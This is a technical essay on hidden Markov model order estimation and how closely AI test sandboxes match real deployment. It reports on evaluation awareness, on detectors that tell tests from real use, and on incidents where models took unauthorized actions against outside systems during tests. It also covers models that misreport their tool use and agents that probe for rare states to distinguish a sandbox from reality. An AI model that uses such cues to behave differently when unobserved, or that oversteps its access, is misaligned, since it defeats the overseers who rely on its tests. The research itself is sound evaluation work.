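*Consistent order estimation for nonparametric Hidden Markov Models* (Lehéricy, 2016) extended this to observations of any distribution, for a stationary chain whose transition matrix is invertible. The method fits the probabilities of short strings by penalized least squares. If the states' output distributions are linearly independent, strings of three symbols are enough. If they are only distinct, the required length grows with the order, from 36 symbols for three states to 1,723 for ten, so a builder who doesn't know the order can't choose the length. Neither version covers the parity source, because its transition matrix isn't invertible.

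The error rates are asymmetric in the same way as the confidence limits. In Lehéricy's theorem, the chance of reporting too few states shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, because every model with too few states is at least some fixed distance from the truth. The bound on the chance of reporting too many states shrinks only polynomially. Gassiat and Boucheron prove that this slower rate is partly unavoidable, because for most HMMs no consistent estimator can make the chance of overestimation shrink exponentially.

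Convergence is compatible with the impossibility of an upper limit. Under these theorems, each source has some number of observations after which the estimate is almost always right, but that number depends on the source. On a branching source, a good estimator will report one state until the branch has appeared a few times and then correct its estimate. The builder can never tell from the records whether the last correction has already happened.

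In *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2026) study how much data it takes to estimate hidden states. They consider n independent runs of fixed length, in which each state emits Gaussian readings around its own centre. If the fitted model has the right number of states, the finite-sample bound on the error in the centres shrinks like 1/√n. If it has too many, the bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of four.

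Centres close together also require more data. When the model has the right number of states and two centres form a close pair, halving the distance between them multiplies the data needed for the same bound by 16. With four centres in one cluster, the factor is 4,096. For two-state models, Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet, in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, study the boundary beyond which recovery becomes impossible, for example as the two output distributions merge.

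These rates are discouraging for a scientist who wants to interpret the states, but less so for a sandbox builder. Pham and colleagues' bound on the error in the distribution of the readings shrinks at nearly 1/√n. (It applies to the best-fitting model, which a program may fail to find.)

In practice, the criteria can disagree widely. Khalil and Leung (2026), in *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models*, fitted models with up to 30 states to trading data for Microsoft shares. BIC selected 30 states, the maximum allowed, and their own method selected 15. Their method gives less weight to states that the data rarely visit and to states that behave alike, using a distance similar to the one for merging server states in the case of the writable disk. It then selects the point beyond which further states add little.

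This probably gives a more readable model, but by design the method misses rare branches. If a system spends 99.99% of its time in one state and the rest in a completely different one, the method's effective number of states is 1.0002.

### Assumptions that restore an upper limit

A test designer who needs an upper limit has to get it from outside the data. The designer can assume a known maximum order, which Lehéricy shows allows a lighter penalty, so the estimator is less likely to miss real states. But the data can't lower the maximum with any confidence, because a branch with fewer states than the maximum can still be too rare to appear. If the designer assumes at most 50 states, the upper limit stays at 50 however simple the records look. The assumption is defensible when the designer has the machine's specification. For example, a controller with 16 bits of memory has at most 65,536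 states.

Another assumption, which does let the data settle the rank, is a floor under σₖ, the smallest nonzero singular value of the Hankel matrix. With 100,000 independent runs, the typical error in the matrix is about 0.003, so if the floor is 0.01, the builder can find the rank by counting the singular values above 0.005. This assumption rules out rare branches, because a branch of probability e adds only singular values of at most e to those of the coin flips.

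The designer must also assume that the matrix spans the longest delay. The parity source passes in every short table, where the rank is one. In a table of 250 past symbols and 251 future ones, taken from the start of a frame, the second singular value is about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁶. Such a floor seems hard to defend for a service known only from its logs, because it amounts to assuming that nothing rare or long delayed exists.

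Fast mixing means that a source's past soon has little effect on its output. Suppose that, given the last ten symbols, earlier ones never change the distribution of the next symbol by more than δ. With two symbols, a machine with 1,024 states can store the last ten and keep d within δ times the length of the test. This limits only the size of an approximate model, because the exact order may still be infinite. A designer could defend the assumption of fast mixing for sensor noise or the delays on a busy network, but it is false for files, passwords, queues and scheduled jobs, since their purpose is to carry information over long periods.

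The safest assumption is a fixed time limit, because the designer can enforce it. A test of T two-valued observations then needs at most T bits of state, by the transcript bound. For one frame of the parity source, the bound is 501 bits, while the smallest machine needs about 10. The bound is loose, but it holds even if a rare branch exists. It doesn't specify which probabilities to use, so a sandbox with enough memory may still behave wrongly.

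Designers can also state how much error they accept instead of asking for the exact order. If a branch would be obvious on sight, such as an error message the builder has never seen, then after N runs without one, designers can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/N. After 10,000 runs, that bound is 0.0003. It limits how often such a surprise occurs but not how large it is, and it doesn't cover a branch that looks like coin flips.

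### When rare differences matter

For many tests the exact order hardly matters. If the world enters a branch in one run out of 10,000 and the sandbox never does, the agent's average scores in the two differ by at most 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent fails in 2% of runs, an estimate of the failure rate from 10,000 runs has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, fourteen times the largest error the missing branch could cause. The builder would do better to run more tests than to look for the branch.

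This reply fails when the test is about rare behaviour. If an agent always deletes the backups in the branch missing from the sandbox and never elsewhere, a million real runs will contain about 100 deletions, while sandbox runs will contain none.

It also fails when the agent can seek the branch out. The figure of one in 10,000 is how often the people or programs that produced the records entered the branch. If each restart of a service has a one in 10,000 chance of opening the branch, an agent that restarts it 10,000 times will enter the branch at least once with probability 0.63. If a secret command opens it, like the code for the safe, an agent that knows the command can enter on every run.

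The parity machine is just as easy to distinguish from its sandbox if the agent may choose the 500 bits. An agent that sends all zeros gets a 0 back nine times in ten from the real machine and half the time from the coin-flipping sandbox. After twenty frames, it can tell the two apart with about 98% accuracy, without knowing the subset.

A builder with the same access to the real machine can find the subset just as directly, by sending a single 1 among zeros and checking whether most replies change. Using 25 replies for each position, or 12,500 frames in all, the builder can identify the whole subset with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) shows that the parity source meets its general conditions for learning when the learner can choose the beginning of a string and receive a random continuation. *Model Stealing for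 Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) also uses such queries to get around the computational hardness. Before testing an agent that can act, a builder should therefore try to experiment on the real system at least as freely as the agent will be able to, instead of collecting more logs.

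## Language-model agents in simulated deployments

A builder can't safely experiment on the real system if the agent under test might damage it. Some evaluators nevertheless let agents reach the live internet, on purpose or by mistake, until several incidents led them to restrict access in the summer of 2026.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing the transcripts. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in a test that deliberately allowed live access (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude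 took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By September Anthropic had cut off most outbound internet traffic and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test (Fortune, 2026).

*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, published by The Next Web, reports that Anthropic's test instructions described a simulation without internet access. The models therefore had reason to mistake the real world for a sandbox. When the total variation distance d between sandbox and world is small, it is hard for an agent to tell which one it is in, so a realistic sandbox needs barriers that still hold when the agent is wrong about where it is.

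The main 2026 studies of simulated deployments change what goes into the sandbox and measure how the agent, or a second model acting as a detector, responds. None of them computes a minimal realization, counts states, or estimates the rank of a Hankel matrix. The theory helps mainly in working out what their measurements prove.

### Replaying real conversations

The largest study avoids simulating most of the world. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method that the AI company OpenAI uses before releasing a model. They take a real conversation with an earlier model, cut it after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next reply. They use the share of replies that contain a given kind of misbehaviour as their forecast of its rate after release.

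The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing a tool's output. The researchers finalized the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for the other three models were retrospective.

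The transcript is always a sufficient state for a sandbox, and here the evaluator has a real one. If the new model replies without using tools, the sandbox doesn't have to produce any further observations, so it needs no hidden state. Two sources of error remain. Users may talk differently to the new model than they did to the earlier one in these conversations, and the software around the model may differ from the software in real use.

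OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and deployment. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies, so any forecasts of roughly the right order of magnitude would correlate strongly with them.

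A simpler forecast for GPT-5.4 is that every rate of misbehaviour will stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation is probably most useful for detecting changes, which evaluators most need to know about before a release. OpenAI has since applied the method to GPT-6 Astra, using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

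### Where the forecasts went wrong

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The GPT-5.2 rate of 11.0 would have been a better prediction.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. This splits the error into two factors:

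forecast / actual rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / actual rate).

A prefix is the part of the conversation before the cut. All of these rates are calculated from replies written by GPT-5.4, but the old prefixes come from GPT-5.2's deployment and the new ones from GPT-5.4's. The first factor therefore measures the error from using old conversations. The second measures the error from the simulated environment, because it compares replayed and real replies after the same kind of conversation.

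The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software in real use. If they are right, adding hidden state to the sandbox would not have helped much.

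Even when d is very small, the relative error in a small rate can be large. The two rates for calculator hacking differ by 33.5 per 100,000, which shows only that d is at least 0.000335. To guarantee that a forecast of such a rate is at least half the true value, an evaluator would need a d below about 0.00018.

According to OpenAI, the method works only for behaviour that occurs at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. The rare branch in the previous case could be missed in the same way.

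Williams and colleagues give an upper limit on how often new kinds of misbehaviour occur. They audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, found no new kinds, and concluded with 95% confidence that none occurs more than about 2.9 times in 100,000 conversations. This assumes that the audit detects any new kind that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. The evidence for the first assumption is thin because it comes from one case. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only new kind across all four deployments, and their audit of a simulated deployment would have found it before release.

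### What a detector's score proves

Williams and colleagues also tested whether replayed conversations look like tests. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation, and searched the written reasoning of the model under test, also GPT-5.2, for signs of suspicion. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives these rates:

| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
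|---|---|---|---|
| Detector answers "evaluation" | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning considers how overseers will judge the model | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The replayed rates are all within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones, and all slightly lower.

With equal numbers of tests and real conversations, no detector can have an accuracy above (1 + d)/2. Any measured accuracy therefore gives a lower limit on the distance:

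d ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1.

If a model distinguishes tests from deployment with accuracy 0.8, then d is at least 0.6. The difference between the two rates of answering "evaluation" is also a lower bound on d. For traditional tests, this bound is 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.935. For replayed conversations it is only 0.0026, though the samples are so large that this is about four standard errors from zero.

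A better detector might find a difference that GPT-5.2 missed, so the small figure doesn't show that d is small. As with the number of hidden states, the data can give only a lower limit on d.

### Tools that depend on outside state

Replaying a conversation gets harder when the new model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a run, and what each call returns depends on files, servers and the agent's earlier commands. Rebuilding this environment exactly may be impossible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

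Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by the company's own employees. They chose runs for which they had the full state of the code, and gave the tool simulator four sources of information:

| Information | How the simulator can use it |
|---|---|
| The original run | Give the same reply to the same call, including failures such as a service outage |
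| The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container | Run commands that need no network and return the real results |
| A database of calls and replies from other runs | See what replies from each tool usually look like |
| Read-only access to network services | Find out what a request would probably have returned |

The container stores the agent's edits to disk. Read-only access to outside services provides their existing data but doesn't record the agent's changes. If the agent sends a message, the real outbox will not contain it, so the simulator has to store it. The original run covers only one sequence of actions, and Williams and colleagues note that it helps less when the new model takes different actions.

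A detector based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same conversation and had to pick the real one. With none of the four sources, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, this rose to 49.5%, while guessing would give 50%. Each source tested appeared to help on its own, and the gains appeared to add up.

A test with pairs needs a different formula, because the detector can look for clues in both continuations. The two orders of a pair are indistinguishable with probability at least (1 − d)², and in that case the detector can only guess. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1 − (1 − d)²/2, which gives

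d ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − accuracy)).

An accuracy of 0.8 shows a distance of at least 0.37 when measured on pairs of transcripts, and at least 0.6 when measured on single transcripts. For the tool simulator, the lower limit on d falls from about 0.52 without the extra information to about 0.005 with it. Some of the distance may come from the agents rather than the tools, because GPT-5.4 produced the real continuations and GPT-5.5 produced the simulated ones.

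A more direct check is to run the old agent in the simulation and compare its behaviour with the real record. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's simulated and real misbehaviour rates agreed just about within the error bars. This check doesn't limit d either, but it tests the simulation on the quantities the evaluator wants to predict.

The main obstacle here is getting the probabilities for the next reply right, not memory. Suppose a run has 300 tool calls, each call and its reply together take 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and there are 100,000 possible tokens. By the transcript bound, about five million bits, or 0.6 megabytes, are enough to store the run. But even if the simulator's probabilities for each reply are within a distance of 0.001 of the real ones, d for the whole run can reach 0.26.

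### Simulated internet services

The UK AI Security Institute later studied its own incident with simulated tools and no internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also ran eight recent models through 100 simulated security exercises in which another language model wrote the replies from websites and tools. The researchers could read the models' full written reasoning.

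In a majority of runs, most of the models considered whether internet services such as the code-hosting site GitHub were simulated, but every model except OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the others. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the conclusions.

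The 89% figure alone doesn't give a lower limit on d. An evaluator would also need to know how often Astra makes the same statement in real exercises of the same kind. The rate in real use isn't zero. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models showed awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal traffic, and in the Institute's own incident, Claude Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a sandbox as important evidence even if the model says nothing around it is real.

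Some of the models looked for evidence that is hard to fake. Claude Opus 5, for example, considered checking whether a website's security certificate was cryptographically valid. A digital signature is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the secret key, and giving the simulator more memory wouldn't change that. A text-generating simulator can output text saying the check succeeded, but an agent that could do the arithmetic itself might find that the signature is invalid.

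The measured rate of awareness also depends on how the evaluator checks for it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it said it was an alignment evaluation 45% of the time. Later Claude models took fewer unsanctioned actions and suspected a test more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the drop in unsanctioned actions is due to better alignment and how much to the suspicion.

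### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

An agent may suspect that it is being tested because of its task or because of how its environment responds. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task-driven from environment-driven awareness. Simulating more state can remove only environment-driven awareness.

For example, suppose a test always asks the agent to help retrain an AI model, but only one in 1,000 real requests does so. The agent receives such a request with probability 1 in the test and 0.001 in real use, so d is at least 0.999 however realistic the sandbox's replies are. A better simulation can reduce only the distance that remains once the request is given. Souly and colleagues point out that this may be enough, because if such requests occur in real use, they will arouse the same suspicion there, and the test still represents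 those cases fairly.

The researchers kept the tasks fixed and changed the surroundings. They took real sessions in which the Institute's staff had used the coding agent Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and ran them again in a simulated environment. To make it realistic, they inspected Claude Code's network requests and copied its tools and its way of managing long conversations. When given pairs of one real and one simulated session, the models they tested had trouble telling which was which. The best model was right 62% of the time, so d is at least 0.13.

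When the environment stayed the same but the tasks gave the agent a chance to sabotage safety research, the models recognised the tests much more easily. In their explanations, they often mentioned the unusually sensitive situation and the high stakes.

Format can also reveal a test. In Williams and colleagues' study, the detector mostly recognised traditional tests by exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that format and artificial-looking inputs made up over 90% of the stated reasons for suspecting a test in models with under five billion parameters. In models with around 12 billion, the share was about 60%, and more of the reasons concerned the purpose of the request. These models are all small by current standards, but the trend suggests that removing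 format cues will do less to disguise tests as agents improve.

### Attempts to make tests more realistic

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use more computation for each simulated reply. The simulator drafts several versions, then revises them after a copy of the agent under test criticises them. The copy then chooses the version that looks most like real use. They also place the agent inside a real coding program such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tool descriptions match those in deployment.

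They measured how often the agent judged a simulated transcript more realistic than a real one:

| Agent | Original simulation | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even after the improvement, the distance d for Opus 4.8 is at least 0.63. Some of that distance probably comes from the difference in tasks, because the real transcripts were ordinary chats and the simulated ones were alignment tests. In coding tests, the two techniques together worked better than either alone.

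Ahlqvist and colleagues describe this kind of prompted comparison as closer to an upper bound on a model's awareness, and spontaneous remarks as a lower bound. Both give only lower limits on the distance d, because a model may fail to notice a difference even when asked to look for one.

The revised tests were more realistic but kept less closely to the situation the evaluator wanted to study, since the tempting opportunity often never arises in a more ordinary conversation. Always choosing the most convincing reply may also distort the simulation, because a sandbox needs to produce each reply with the right probability, and a real server sometimes gives an odd one.

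A sandbox must also give the agent information in the right form. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks with a hidden danger, such as putting a bacterial culture into a refrigerator meant for chemicals. The information that revealed the danger was always available, but its form ranged from a chat question about an imaginary robot to camera images from a simulated robot arm that the model controlled. The share of runs with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The increase came entirely from the three models with publicly available weights. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. Realization theory requires the observations themselves to match, and these three models behaved very differently when they got the same facts in a summary.

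Another approach is to simulate only the end of a real session. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cuts public recordings of coding sessions at a natural break and has a language model play the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges. It steers each session towards a situation of interest, such as one where the agent needs to edit a file it has no permission to change.

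A judge compared 90 of these sessions with other real ones and found them more realistic 42% of the time. The original sessions, without the simulated ending, scored 43%. Tests that a model had written from scratch scored 29%. The shared beginning probably explains much of the success, since a large part of each transcript was real. Differences between the original sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in the scores.

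Across 900 such tests, no agent said outright that it was in an evaluation, though five expressed some doubt. One of the five, Kimi K3, thought a made-up hash (a code that identifies stored data), supposedly from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, looked fake. The sandbox lacked one specific fact about the outside world, which read-only access to the site might have supplied.
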